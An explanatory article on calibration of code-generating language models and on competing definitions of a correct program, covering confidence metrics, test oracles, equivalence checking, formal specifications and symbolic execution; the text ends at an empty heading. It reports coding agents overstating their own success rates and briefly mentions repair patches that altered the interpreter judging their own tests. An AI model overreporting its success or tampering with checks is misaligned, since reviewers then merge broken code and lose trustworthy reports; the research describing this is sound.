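# Calibration of code generation models and the problem of defining a correct program

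## What calibration means for generated code

A code generation model is a language model that writes computer programs, usually from a description in plain English or from the unfinished code around a developer's cursor. A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the chance that a particular program is correct, and a developer can use it to decide how closely to check the code. The scores are calibrated if they match the proportion of programs that are correct, so that 80% of the programs with a score of 0.8 are correct.

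Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, give an example of a score that does not match. They had GPT-3.5, a model from OpenAI, continue a Python function that begins

`def clear(self, tag: Optional[Hashable] = None) -> None:`

and the model produced

`self.jobs[:] = [job for job in self.jobs if job.tag != tag]`

GPT-3.5 gave the tokens (short pieces of text) in this line a mean probability of 91%, but the line is wrong. The function almost certainly comes from Schedule, an open-source Python library that runs jobs at set times, where `clear` should delete every job with a given label. Schedule stores a job's labels in a set named `job.tags`, but the line checks `job.tag`, the method that adds labels. A method never equals a label, so every job meets the condition for staying in the list and `clear` deletes nothing.

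Spiess and colleagues tested thousands of line completions. Of those with an average probability above 90%, only 52% passed their tests.

The models in that work are old by now: gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct (the GPT-3.5 of the example), OpenAI's Codex from 2021 and CodeGen2-16B from 2023. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists September 28, 2026 as the shutdown date for the first. Newer models have also been overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents, which read files and make edits over many steps, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. A second agent built on the same model then reviewed each finished change and estimated the probability that it was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% success on average and achieved 35%. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61%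 and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. These results describe the start of 2026, and OpenAI shut down GPT-5.2-Codex in July of that year.

### How a model writes a program

A token may be a whole word, part of a variable name or a bracket. At each step the model takes the prompt and everything it has written so far, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, often simply the likeliest, appends it, and repeats the step until the output ends. Every token in the finished program therefore has a probability, and the 91% above is the mean of those probabilities over the $n$ tokens of the line:

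$$p_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(\tau_i)$$

The probability of the line is the product of its token probabilities, not that mean, and twenty tokens at 0.91 each multiply to about 0.15. More importantly, neither number measures what the program does when it runs. Training teaches a model to predict the next token of existing text, so a high probability means that a token is likely to appear in that position. `job.tag != tag` resembles a lot of real Python, so its tokens can get high probabilities regardless of what the program does.

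A code model's token probabilities can be well calibrated for predicting the next token, the task it was trained for. Spiess and colleagues found this for Codex when "correct" meant guessing the exact next token. But token probabilities can be a poor indicator of whether a finished program works. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) compares passing and failing programs from four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python tasks, the mean token probability for one of these models, CodeLlama, was 0.962 for programs that passed and 0.956 for programs that failed. On BigCodeBench, whose 1,140 tasks rely more on software libraries, failing programs had the higher mean, 0.956 compared with 0.943 for passing ones. In one pair of solutions to the same task, the mean token probabilities are about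 the same, although the correct program compares every pair of elements in a list and the incorrect one compares only neighbours.

### Specifications, reference solutions and tests

Judging whether a program is correct requires something to compare it with. A specification is a statement of what the program should do, in plain language or formal logic. For `clear`, it is a sentence in the documentation stating that the function should delete all jobs with the given label, or all jobs if the caller gives no label. A reference solution is a human-written program treated as the correct answer. For `clear`, it is the line Schedule's developers wrote, which keeps a job only if `tag not in job.tags`. A test suite is a set of inputs and checks, and a program passes only if every check succeeds. A test of `clear` might create three jobs, label one of them "daily", clear that label and check that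 two jobs remain. GPT-3.5's line would fail this test because all three jobs would remain.

Spiess and colleagues took their line-completion tasks from *DyPyBench*, a collection of 50 open-source Python projects and their tests (Bouzenia, Krishan and Pradel, 2024). They selected 1,988 functions in which the tests execute every line, had each model fill in a line, and ran the tests. Whether the tests passed determined each completion's correctness label, which marks a generated program as correct or incorrect.

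### Why a user wants a probability

Confidence scores are useful because developers usually cannot check every program perfectly. Tests are often missing or incomplete, and careful reading takes time. Spiess and colleagues describe a possible policy in which a team accepts high-confidence code after a light review, reviews medium-confidence code more carefully, and rejects low-confidence code or rewrites the prompt.

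The right thresholds depend on how long reviews take and how much time missed bugs waste, and a calibrated probability lets a developer calculate them. Suppose that a review takes 10 minutes and always catches and fixes a bug, while a missed bug wastes 100 minutes later. If a program has probability $p$ of being correct, skipping the review wastes $100(1-p)$ minutes on average, so skipping saves time only when $p$ is above 0.9. A developer who took GPT-3.5's average token probability at face value would skip the review for completions scored above 0.9, of which 52% passed their tests. If the tests correctly judge which programs work, skipping would waste an average of 48 minutes per completion, nearly five times as long as the review takes.

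Kaddour and colleagues consider a similar policy for agents, in which a team automatically merges changes with a high estimated probability of success and sends the rest to human reviewers. Across all their models and prompts, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 0.7 or higher, so with a threshold of 0.7, most of the failures would have been merged without review. Only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 0.3.

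### The definition

A confidence score is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1].$$

The left side is the share of correct programs among those with score $p$. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be right.

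The condition applies to groups of programs, so no single program can violate it. If GPT-3.5's scores were calibrated, about 9 in every 100 lines with a score of 91% would still be wrong, and the `clear` line could be one of them. The evidence of miscalibration is the 52% figure. The probability is also defined over a population of tasks, so a score that is calibrated on short exercises may be badly off on a large project.

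The formula is meaningless without a definition of "correct". Guo and colleagues wrote it for classifiers, such as networks that name the object in a picture, where a prediction is correct if it equals the true class. A coding task can have many good solutions, but strict equality would count a program as correct only if it matched the reference solution character for character. In the measures they compute, Spiess and colleagues therefore replace equality with a "correct" label that they define differently depending on the experiment. About 33% of GPT-3.5's line completions passed all the tests, but only about 24% matched the original line, so the same confidence scores can be better calibrated under one definition than under the other. Neither definition covers everything a user may care about. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) points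 out that most earlier work compared confidence with general or functional correctness and left out security.

### Measuring miscalibration on ten programs

No finite sample can test the condition at every value of $p$, because most exact scores occur once or never. Researchers therefore sort programs into groups, or bins, with similar scores, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of programs that are correct. Take ten programs, already labelled, with only two different scores:

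| Confidence | Programs | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

A reliability diagram groups programs into bins by confidence and plots the share of correct programs in each bin against that confidence. Calibrated scores lie on the diagonal. Both points here, (0.9, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.4), fall below it, which means overconfidence. As Guo and colleagues caution, the diagram does not show how many programs each bin holds, so a large gap may be based on only a few programs.

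Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by bin size. With $n$ programs in bins $S_1, \dots, S_M$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|S_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{corr}(S_m) - \text{conf}(S_m)\bigr|$$

where corr is the share correct in the bin and conf the average confidence. For the ten programs, ECE is $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.20$.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each score $p_i$ and the label $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one:

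$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. Each of the three correct programs at 0.9 contributes 0.01, and each of the two incorrect ones contributes 0.81. Each of the five programs at 0.5 contributes 0.25, whether or not it is correct. The sum is $0.03 + 1.62 + 1.25 = 2.90$, and dividing by the ten programs gives a Brier score of 0.29. More than half of the total comes from the two incorrect programs at 0.9.

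Whether 0.29 is good depends on how hard the programs were to predict. The usual yardstick is a forecaster who knows only the base rate $r$, the share of all programs in the sample that are correct, and gives $r$ as the score for every program. A share $r$ of the programs then contributes $(1-r)^2$ each and the rest contribute $r^2$, which gives a reference Brier score of

$$B_{\text{ref}} = r(1-r)^2 + (1-r)r^2 = r(1-r).$$

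Five of the ten programs are correct, so $r = 0.5$ and the reference is 0.25. The skill score is the proportional improvement on it:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{B_{\text{ref}} - B}{B_{\text{ref}}} = \frac{0.25 - 0.29}{0.25} = -0.16$$

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and the base-rate forecast has a skill of 0. A negative value means that the user would have done better to ignore the individual scores and assume 50% throughout. (That constant forecast would also have an ECE of zero, although it says nothing about which programs are correct.)

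A good skill score can be a small number. Spiess and colleagues mention that the German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast, and that the data journalism site FiveThirtyEight reported about 0.13 for its World Cup predictions. On the line completions, GPT-3.5's average token probability had an ECE of 0.46 and a Brier score of 0.41 against a reference score of 0.22, which gives a skill score of −0.87.

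### Accuracy and discrimination are separate properties

Accuracy is the share of programs that are correct, and it can rise while calibration gets worse. Guo and colleagues compared two image-classification networks, one with 5 layers and one with 110. The smaller network's average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. The larger network made fewer errors, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy.

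Discrimination is how well a score ranks correct programs above incorrect ones. The usual measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct program has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average. The ten programs form 25 pairs of one correct and one incorrect program. The correct program has the higher score in 9 pairs, the two tie in 12, and the incorrect program has the higher score in 4. AUC is therefore $(9 + 6)/25 = 0.60$.

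Replacing every 0.9 with 0.6 and every 0.5 with 0.4 lowers ECE to zero and raises the skill score to 0.04, but AUC stays at 0.60 because the order of the programs has not changed. Spiess and colleagues got a similar result when they asked GPT-3.5 whether its own solutions to the HumanEval tasks were correct and used the probability of "True" as the score. The raw scores had an AUC of 0.73 and an ECE of 0.37. An adjustment fitted on labelled examples lowered ECE to 0.11 and left AUC at 0.73.

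A more accurate model is not necessarily better at distinguishing its correct programs from its incorrect ones. On MBPP+, a set of 378 introductory Python problems, Rathnasuriya and Yang kept only the 10% of each model's programs with the highest average token probability. For CodeLlama, this raised the share that passed from 46.0% to 65.8%. For OpenCoder, a much stronger model, the share barely changed, from 71.2% to 71.1%, so its confidence did not help identify correct programs.

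GPT-3.5's confidence in its line completions is badly calibrated but still helps rank them. Completions with confidence above 90% passed only 52% of the time, compared with 33% for all completions, and the AUC of the average token probability was 0.68. A developer could reasonably use that score to decide which completions to try first, as long as they don't read 91% as a 91% chance that the code works.

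## Deciding what counts as a correct program

ECE, the Brier score and AUC all assume that the correctness labels are accurate, but producing those labels requires choosing a definition of "correct". The six main options are exact match with a reference solution, textual or structural similarity to it, passing a test suite, semantic equivalence to a reference solution, satisfying a formal specification, and approval by a person. Each can produce false passes, where an incorrect program is marked correct, and false fails, where a correct program is marked incorrect.

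### The largest-element task

Suppose a user wants a Python function that will "return the position of the largest element" in a list of whole numbers. Python counts positions from zero, so the answer for `[3, 8, 5]` is 1. The request does not cover ties or empty lists. Here are two programs that a model might write:

```python
def first_max(xs):
    return xs.index(max(xs))

def last_max(xs):
    best = -1
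    for i in range(len(xs)):
        if best == -1 or xs[i] >= xs[best]:
            best = i
    return best
```

For `[4, 9, 9]`, `first_max` returns 1 and `last_max` returns 2. For an empty list, `first_max` stops with an error and `last_max` returns −1. The programs are not equivalent, but both do what the user asked, because each returns the position of a largest element whenever the list has one.

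Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, write intended behaviour as a relation $R$, where $(x, y) \in R$ means that $y$ is a valid output for input $x$. The domain of $R$ is the set of valid inputs. A program $p$ is correct if

$$\forall x \in \text{dom}(R), \quad (x, p(x)) \in R.$$

For the largest-element task, $R$ pairs `[4, 9, 9]` with both 1 and 2. The empty list has no largest element, so on the natural reading it is outside the domain, and a program may do anything with it.

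A third program is wrong:

```python
def from_zero(xs):
    best, pos = 0, 0
    for i, x in enumerate(xs):
        if x > best:
            best, pos = x, i
    return pos
```

A reasonable tester might try lists with the largest element in the middle, at the start and at the end: `[3, 8, 5]`, `[7, 2, 4]` and `[1, 2, 6]`. The program correctly returns 1, 0 and 2. But `best` starts at 0, so no negative number can replace it, and for `[-5, -2, -9]` the program returns 0 instead of 1.

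### The oracle problem

Judging even a single run of a program requires some way of knowing the right answer. Software testers call a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour a test oracle, a term that dates from a 1978 paper by William Howden. The difficulty of getting one is the test oracle problem, and the standard survey is *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015).

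Barr and colleagues compare each oracle $D$ with a "ground truth" $G$, an imaginary oracle that is always right. For a record $a$ of what went into a program and what came out, $D$ is sound if

$$D(a) \Rightarrow G(a)$$

and complete if

$$G(a) \Rightarrow D(a).$$

A sound oracle gives no false passes, and a complete one gives no false fails. In general, an oracle cannot be both.

The survey sorts oracles by where their information comes from. Some rest on a formal specification. Others are derived from something else, such as a second, independently written version of the program. A benchmark uses its reference solution in roughly this way. Implicit oracles require no knowledge of the task and detect obvious failures such as crashes, although a crash can be acceptable, since a caller may want `first_max` to stop with an error on an empty list. Where none of these is adequate, a person has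 to judge.

An oracle judges particular runs, but a correctness label covers the whole program, so the label can be wrong because no test used an input that exposes the error, or because the expected output was itself wrong or too narrow. All three expected outputs for `from_zero` were correct, so it passes because the tests lack an input that exposes its error.

### Matching the text of a reference

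Exact match accepts a program only if its text is identical to the reference solution. Once a reference exists, the check takes almost no computation because nobody has to run any code. False passes are rare and come mainly from errors in the reference, but false fails are common. With `first_max` as the reference, exact match rejects `last_max` and would also reject `first_max` with `xs` renamed to `numbers`. Spiess and colleagues call the criterion "overly strict" and prefer tests.

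Experiments on program repair give an idea of how strict exact match is. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, audited 33 studies and benchmarks of patches, which are changes to existing code. In one of the studies, 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed syntactically from the developers' own, so exact match would have rejected at least a quarter of the 177.

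Similarity scores relax the criterion by giving partial credit. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many short runs of tokens a candidate shares with a reference. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, adapted it to code with a weighted sum:

$$\text{CodeBLEU} = \alpha\,\text{BLEU} + \beta\,\text{BLEU}_{\text{weight}} + \gamma\,\text{Match}_{\text{ast}} + \delta\,\text{Match}_{\text{df}}$$

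CodeBLEU's second term gives more weight to keywords such as `return`. The third compares syntax trees, which represent how the parts of a program nest, and the fourth compares data flow, or which variables get their values from which others. Ren and colleagues added data flow because of cases like a function that computes the mean of an array but returns the wrong variable. That function scores 95.47 out of 100 on BLEU and 100 on syntax-tree match. CodeBLEU can still score a correct program too low, as in their example of one that differs from the reference only in a variable name and scores below 90.

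Turning such a score into a yes-or-no label requires a threshold, and no threshold works well if correct and incorrect programs have similar scores. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) found substantial overlap between the BLEU scores of Codex's correct and incorrect solutions. *CONCUR* (2026) reports the same for CodeBLEU on concurrent programs, which run several threads of work at once. The correct programs had a median score of 0.536 on a scale from 0 to 1, but some incorrect ones scored higher.

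Dristi and Dwyer (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, use palindrome detection as an example. Changing one `!=` to `==` produces a function that rejects "noon" and accepts "ab", yet its surface similarity to the original is 0.99. A correct version that compares the string with its reverse has a surface similarity of only 0.48. Across pairs of programs that behave identically, scores from CodeBLEU and three other metrics rose and fell with surface similarity. CodeBLEU now serves better as a supplementary measure than as a label for correctness. *PROBE* (2026), a code generation benchmark, uses it as a supplement and takes the highest score over all available references, which helps only with alternatives that someone has already written.

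### Passing a test suite

Tests check a program's behavior, whatever its code looks like. `first_max` and `last_max` both pass the three tests above, as they should. Chen and colleagues, who introduced HumanEval, argued for tests partly because developers use them to judge code.

Testing programs takes more work than matching them to a reference solution, because somebody has to write the tests and build an environment in which the code runs. Running unknown code is also risky. Chen and colleagues built a sandbox to stop generated programs from altering the host machine or sending data out of it.

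False passes are unavoidable. A list can have any length, so the task has infinitely many inputs, and a suite tries only finitely many (HumanEval averages 7.7 tests per problem). A wrong program can pass any finite suite by storing the expected answers in a table, returning them for the tested inputs and returning 0 for everything else. Real mistakes are usually less contrived, and testing works as well as it does because most programs treat similar inputs alike. But this helps only if the suite includes the right kinds of input. `from_zero` is correct on every list that contains a positive number, so a million tests on such lists would not expose its bug.

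False fails come from expected outputs that are wrong or too narrow. A fourth test that expects 1 for `[4, 9, 9]` would fail `last_max`. In the notation of Agarwal and colleagues, the remedy is to pair each test input $x_i$ with the set $Y_i$ of all its correct outputs, and to pass a program $p$ if $p(x_i) \in Y_i$ for every $i$. The set for `[4, 9, 9]` is $\{1, 2\}$. Many test suites instead compare the output with a single value, often the reference solution's output.

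Wu and colleagues point out that if the programs stay the same and behave deterministically, adding tests can only shrink the set that passes. This can reduce false passes, but it cannot reduce false fails and may increase them. Whether the extra rejections are right depends on the expected outputs in the new tests.

The software that runs the tests can also fail. Wu and colleagues describe a re-examination of early repair systems in which some patches changed the interpreter for PHP, a programming language, and the patched interpreter helped determine whether its own tests passed. Some tests are also flaky, meaning that the same code can pass on one run and fail on another.

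### Equivalence to a reference solution

Two programs are semantically equivalent if they behave identically on every permitted input, so judging correctness by equivalence doesn't depend on a sample of inputs. Under this definition, any rewrite of `first_max` that preserves its behaviour is correct, and `from_zero` is incorrect even if nobody thought of negative numbers. However, equivalence is difficult to establish.

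No algorithm can decide equivalence for all pairs of programs. To see why, suppose that a checker `equivalent(p, q)` always finished with the right answer. Take any program `a` and any input `i`, and write

```python
def t(xs):
    a(i)
    return first_max(xs)
```

with any output or error from `a` suppressed. If `a` eventually halts on `i`, then `t` goes on to behave exactly like `first_max`. If `a` runs forever, `t` never returns anything. So `equivalent(t, first_max)` is true exactly when `a` halts on `i`, and the checker would solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops on a given input.

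Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program halts. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a program $d$ that reads another program's source code and checks whether that program would halt when given its own source. If it would, $d$ runs forever, and otherwise $d$ halts. Given its own source, $d$ would then halt if and only if it did not halt, which is a contradiction.

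Undecidability extends beyond equivalence. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that every property of what programs compute is undecidable unless it holds for all programs or for none. "Returns the position of a largest element" is one such property. The function `t` also shows that this property is undecidable, since `t` is correct exactly when `a` halts. Therefore, no automatic labeller can be perfect for arbitrary programs, even with a perfect specification.

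What the theorem rules out is a single procedure that works for every program. Much remains decidable:

- If there are finitely many inputs and every run is certain to end, a computer can try them all. There are 16,843,008 lists of one to three whole numbers between −128 and 127, which is a manageable number of runs. For lists of ten 32-bit numbers the count is about $10^{96}$, so the question is still decidable but brute force is hopeless.
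- A time limit makes the verdict on any one input decidable, because a run that exceeds the limit counts as a failure.
- Equivalence is decidable for some restricted kinds of program, including finite-state machines, which have a fixed number of internal states.
- A person or a tool may be able to prove a particular pair equivalent, and checking a finished proof is a mechanical task.

Showing that two programs differ is often much easier than showing that they are equivalent, since one input that gives different outputs is enough. Practical equivalence checkers look for such an input, and many may return "unknown".

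### Why equivalence can be the wrong target

Even a perfect equivalence checker would mislabel the programs above. With either `first_max` or `last_max` as the reference, it would reject the other. If the benchmark's author had written `from_zero` as the reference, the checker would reject both correct programs and accept the wrong one.

Requiring a program to be equivalent to a reference solution avoids false passes if the reference is correct. It avoids false fails only if the request also allows just one output for each valid input. Many requests allow several outputs for some inputs, such as when there are ties, and a correct program can then fail because it breaks ties differently from the reference.

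Wu and colleagues describe a study that took 257 patches to Java projects, all labelled correct by earlier work, and compared their behaviour with reference versions on automatically generated inputs. The comparison flagged 16 patches. Inspection showed that ten of these had been mislabelled and six were false alarms, caused in part by inputs that the code was never supposed to handle and by quirks of the reference patches. Differences from a reference are therefore worth inspecting, but in this sample they were too unreliable to justify rejecting patches automatically.

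*TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, includes a harder case, in which the wording of the task does not settle which behaviour is correct. The task, from the DeepSWE benchmark, is to add alerts to a program called Updo. All seven attempts that the audit examined passed the official tests, which do not check the streak counter. When a monitored target recovered, however, all seven reported a completed streak of 2, and so failed a new test that the reference solution passed. The attempts' behaviour and the reference solution's are both self-consistent. All seven attempts are correct under the official tests but incorrect if they must be equivalent to the reference solution.

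### Satisfying a formal specification

A formal specification can describe the relation $R$ directly, without favouring one solution. For a list $a_0, \dots, a_{n-1}$ and a result $r$, the largest-element task becomes

$$n \ge 1 \;\Rightarrow\; 0 \le r < n \;\text{ and }\; a_j \le a_r \text{ for every } j \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } n-1.$$

Both `first_max` and `last_max` satisfy this, and `from_zero` does not. If a verifier (a program that checks proofs about code) confirms that a program meets the specification, the guarantee covers every valid input.

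The errors now come from the specification. If it omits the condition on $a_j$, a function that always returns 0 satisfies it, which is a false pass. If it requires $a_j < a_r$ for every other position, no output is valid for `[4, 9, 9]`, so every program fails. Agarwal and colleagues call a specification sound if it accepts only input-output pairs that the informal request allows, and complete if it accepts all of them. Their example is a search for the leftmost position of a number in a sorted list. That request does settle ties, so a specification that accepts any matching position is too weak.

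Writing specifications takes skill, and so far models do it unreliably. Agarwal and colleagues gave agents 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and asked for specifications in Verus, a verification system for the Rust language. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 77.8% right, and other leading models got between 51.1% and 57.8%. The models often failed to write correct specifications for problems they could solve with correct code. Proving that a program meets its specification takes further work, and a program may be correct even if the verifier fails to find a proof.

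### Approval by a person

A reviewer can use knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as that the user's lists are never empty. Barr and colleagues mention a philosophical argument that a human oracle could be both sound and complete, if correctness is a matter of human judgement. But humans disagree. In one of the studies that Wu and colleagues cover, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five judgements for each patch. All five agreed on 118 patches. On each of the other 71, at least one reviewer must have been wrong, unless the reviewers meant different things by "correct". None of them maintained the projects, and a maintainer might have known what the code was for.

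People also approve things that are false. Barr and colleagues cite an experiment in which people misclassified half of the incorrect statements that a tool had inferred about Java programs. A reviewer can also make the opposite mistake and reject working code because of its style or because they misread the request. Expert time is expensive, and much of the research on human oracles is about reducing the amount of checking.

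### Behaviour beyond the returned value

So far, we have judged a program correct only by the value it returns. Users also care about other properties, and each of them can change whether a program is labeled correct.

**Time limits.** A program that finds the largest element by comparing every element with every other can take $10^{12}$ comparisons on a list of a million numbers, so it would fail a test with a two-second limit. The verdict is fair if the task states the limit, as contest problems do, but it is a false fail if the user has lists of ten elements. The verdict can also depend on the speed of the machine.

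**Nondeterminism.** A program that picks at random among tied elements meets the specification on every run, but its output may differ from that of `first_max` and from one run to the next. The sensible requirement is that every possible output is valid. One passing run is weak evidence of that, particularly for concurrent code, where a bug may appear only when threads interleave in a certain order. *CONCUR* therefore uses Java PathFinder, a tool that explores many such orders.

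**Side effects.** A function could find the right position and then sort the caller's list, and a test that checks only the returned value would pass it. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) raises this problem for an almost identical task, finding the smallest number in a list, where the request does not say whether the function may reorder the list.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews evidence that working code is often insecure. In BaxBench, a benchmark of server programs, attacks succeeded against around half of each model's functionally correct programs. In Kadam's own experiments, leading agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks from another benchmark, SusVibes. Few requests mention attackers, but someone who asks for a login page presumably wants it to keep out unauthorized users. Researchers should state whether their specification includes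 security, because that determines whether these programs count as correct.

### Ambiguous requests

All six definitions assume that somebody knows what the user wanted. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2026) models a task description as a lossy compression of the intended algorithm. It proves a bound on how well a model can do by running its code and revising it. Part of the shortfall in that bound comes from the description's ambiguity, and more test runs do not reduce that part because the test results also lack the information missing from the request.

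*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) rewrites the tasks in MBPP+ to produce three kinds of defective description. Some are ambiguous, with several plausible meanings. Some are incomplete, like the largest-element request. Others have contradictory requirements, so any program must violate at least one.

Mitsui measured how often tests detect an open question of this sort. He built 40 tasks, each with one undecided point and two reference programs that differ only on that point. Three models then wrote 600 test suites from the descriptions, and 42.7% of the suites had no test that one reference passed and the other failed. Such a suite gives both readings the same label, so if the user had only one of them in mind, the other gets a false pass. A suite that separates the readings gives one of them a false fail when the user would have accepted either.

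Anyone collecting labels has to resolve the ambiguities in a task first or allow for them. One sentence about ties would make the largest-element task unambiguous. When nobody can ask the user, labelers can accept every output that a reasonable reading allows, or put the program in an "uncertain" category, which Wu and colleagues recommend keeping in published results. Dropping the uncertain programs without mention would make the requests in the sample look clearer than the ones users write.

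| Definition | Where false passes come from | Where false fails come from | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Errors in the reference | Any other way of writing a correct program | One reference solution |
| Similarity above a threshold | Small edits that change behaviour | Correct programs that look different | A reference and a threshold |
| Passing a test suite | Untested inputs, unchecked side effects, wrong expected outputs | Expected outputs that are wrong or too narrow, flaky tests, unstated time limits | Writing tests and running code safely |
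| Equivalence to a reference | Errors in the reference | Permitted behaviour that differs from the reference | A proof, or a run on every input |
| Formal specification | A specification that is too weak | A specification that is too strong, or a proof that nobody finds | Expert work on the specification and proof |
| Approval by a person | Bugs the reviewer misses | Misread requests, objections to style | Expert time |

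## Checking equivalence and specifications in practice

`from_zero` passed its three tests because none of them used a list of negative numbers. Several tools can search for an input that makes a program fail, and some can prove that none exists.

### Differential testing

Differential testing runs a candidate program and a reference solution on many generated inputs and compares the outputs. The reference solution supplies the expected outputs, so nobody has to write them by hand, and testing ten thousand inputs takes little more human effort than testing ten.

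The choice of inputs still matters. If a generator draws whole numbers between −100 and 100 at random, `from_zero` and `first_max` disagree on about 8% of three-number lists, so a hundred of these lists will almost certainly expose the bug. With ten numbers, they disagree on only about one list in 1,100, because a positive number is nearly always present, and 1,000 random lists miss the bug about 40% of the time. Adding a few lists with no positive numbers works better than adding hundreds more random ones.

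One valid input on which two programs differ shows that they are not equivalent, but agreement is weaker evidence that they are. If the programs differ on a share $d$ of the inputs that the generator produces, then $n$ independent inputs all agree with probability $(1-d)^n$. This falls below 5% once $d$ exceeds about $3/n$, so 1,000 agreements make it unlikely that the programs differ on more than 0.3% of such inputs. `from_zero` differs on only 0.09% of lists of ten, so 1,000 tests could miss the difference.

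Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, used differential testing to check a translator from Rust to Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. They ran both versions of 105 programs on 19,555 test cases in total and found no disagreement. With about 186 cases per program, a translation that was wrong on 1% of inputs could still have passed every test, even if the cases were drawn at random. For one helper function they had redesigned, they ran 420,000 cases and also proved the two versions equivalent.

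### Symbolic execution

Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of particular values. Given a list of two whole numbers, $[a, b]$, `from_zero` compares $a$ with 0, then compares $b$ with the larger of $a$ and 0. Each comparison can go two ways, so there are four routes through the program. The engine records the conditions that lead down each route, which together form that route's path condition.

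`first_max` returns 1 if $b > a$ and 0 otherwise. For each path, the engine can use a solver to check whether any $a$ and $b$ meet the path condition but make `first_max` return a different result from that path. The solver is a program that finds values satisfying a set of constraints or shows that none exist, unless it runs out of time.

| Path condition | `from_zero` returns | `first_max` differs if | Solver's answer |
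|---|---|---|---|
| $a > 0$ and $b > a$ | 1 | $b \le a$ | Impossible |
| $a > 0$ and $b \le a$ | 0 | $b > a$ | Impossible |
| $a \le 0$ and $b > 0$ | 1 | $b \le a$ | Impossible |
| $a \le 0$ and $b \le 0$ | 0 | $b > a$ | $a = -5,\ b = -2$ |

The last row is a counterexample. On `[-5, -2]`, `from_zero` returns 0 and `first_max` returns 1, as anyone can confirm by running them.

If `best` started at the first element instead of at 0, the solver would find every row impossible. That would prove the two programs equivalent on all lists of two whole numbers, which no amount of testing could do, but it would prove nothing about lists of three. Every extra element doubles the number of paths through `from_zero`, so a list of 20 gives more than a million paths. Tools therefore limit the depth or running time of the search, and can miss a bug that appears only in longer lists.

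Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning*, write the general query for programs $i$ and $j$ as

$$\exists x:\; C(x) \wedge PC(x) \wedge \bigl(EO_i(x) \ne EO_j(x)\bigr).$$

$C$ describes the permitted inputs and $PC$ is the path condition. $EO$ is the execution outcome, which includes the returned value, any error and any change to the objects passed in.

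#### The algorithm of Sharma and David

Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, sort a model's programs into groups that behave alike. They use the groups to compute semantic entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, but a labeller could add a reference solution to the pool and accept whatever lands in its group. The algorithm has four steps:

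1. Sample several programs for one task (five in their experiments) and put each invalid program in a group of its own.
2. Run each pair of valid programs symbolically and collect their traces. A trace holds a path condition and the values of the variables, written in terms of the input symbols.
3. Compare the traces that share a path condition. If they all match, put the two programs in the same group.
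4. Enforce transitivity. If A matches B and B matches C, all three go in one group.

The check is bounded, because it explores traces only to a given depth. Sharma and David run CrossHair, a symbolic execution tool for Python, with limits of 5 seconds per condition, 5 seconds per path and 10 seconds per pair of programs. If CrossHair finds no counterexample in that time, they treat the two programs as equivalent. A task with five programs has ten pairs, so checking it takes at most 100 seconds.

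The timeout rule is risky if the groups are used as correctness labels, because it counts "no difference found in ten seconds" as a pass, and complicated programs are the most likely to run out of time. Step 4 can then spread the mistake. Suppose A is wrong, B and C are right, and CrossHair finds a counterexample for A and C but times out on A and B. The timeout counts as a match between A and B, and B matches C, so A joins C's group despite the counterexample. A labeller should record a timeout as "unknown" and never let transitivity override a counterexample.

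Cho and colleagues also use CrossHair, with a limit of 15 seconds per condition, and treat a timeout as equivalence. For pairs that included at least one correct program, CrossHair's verdicts matched the labels from the benchmarks' tests 88.4% of the time on average, though some of the disagreements may be errors in the tests. In one example, ten candidates had all passed the public tests for a contest problem, and CrossHair separated two of them with the input `[0, 0, -1]`, for which one returned 0 and the other 1.

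On contest problems from LiveCodeBench, giving the solver the input limits stated in the problem raised agreement from 72.1% to 86.6%. Without these limits, the solver can report differences on inputs that the program was never supposed to handle.

### Formal verification

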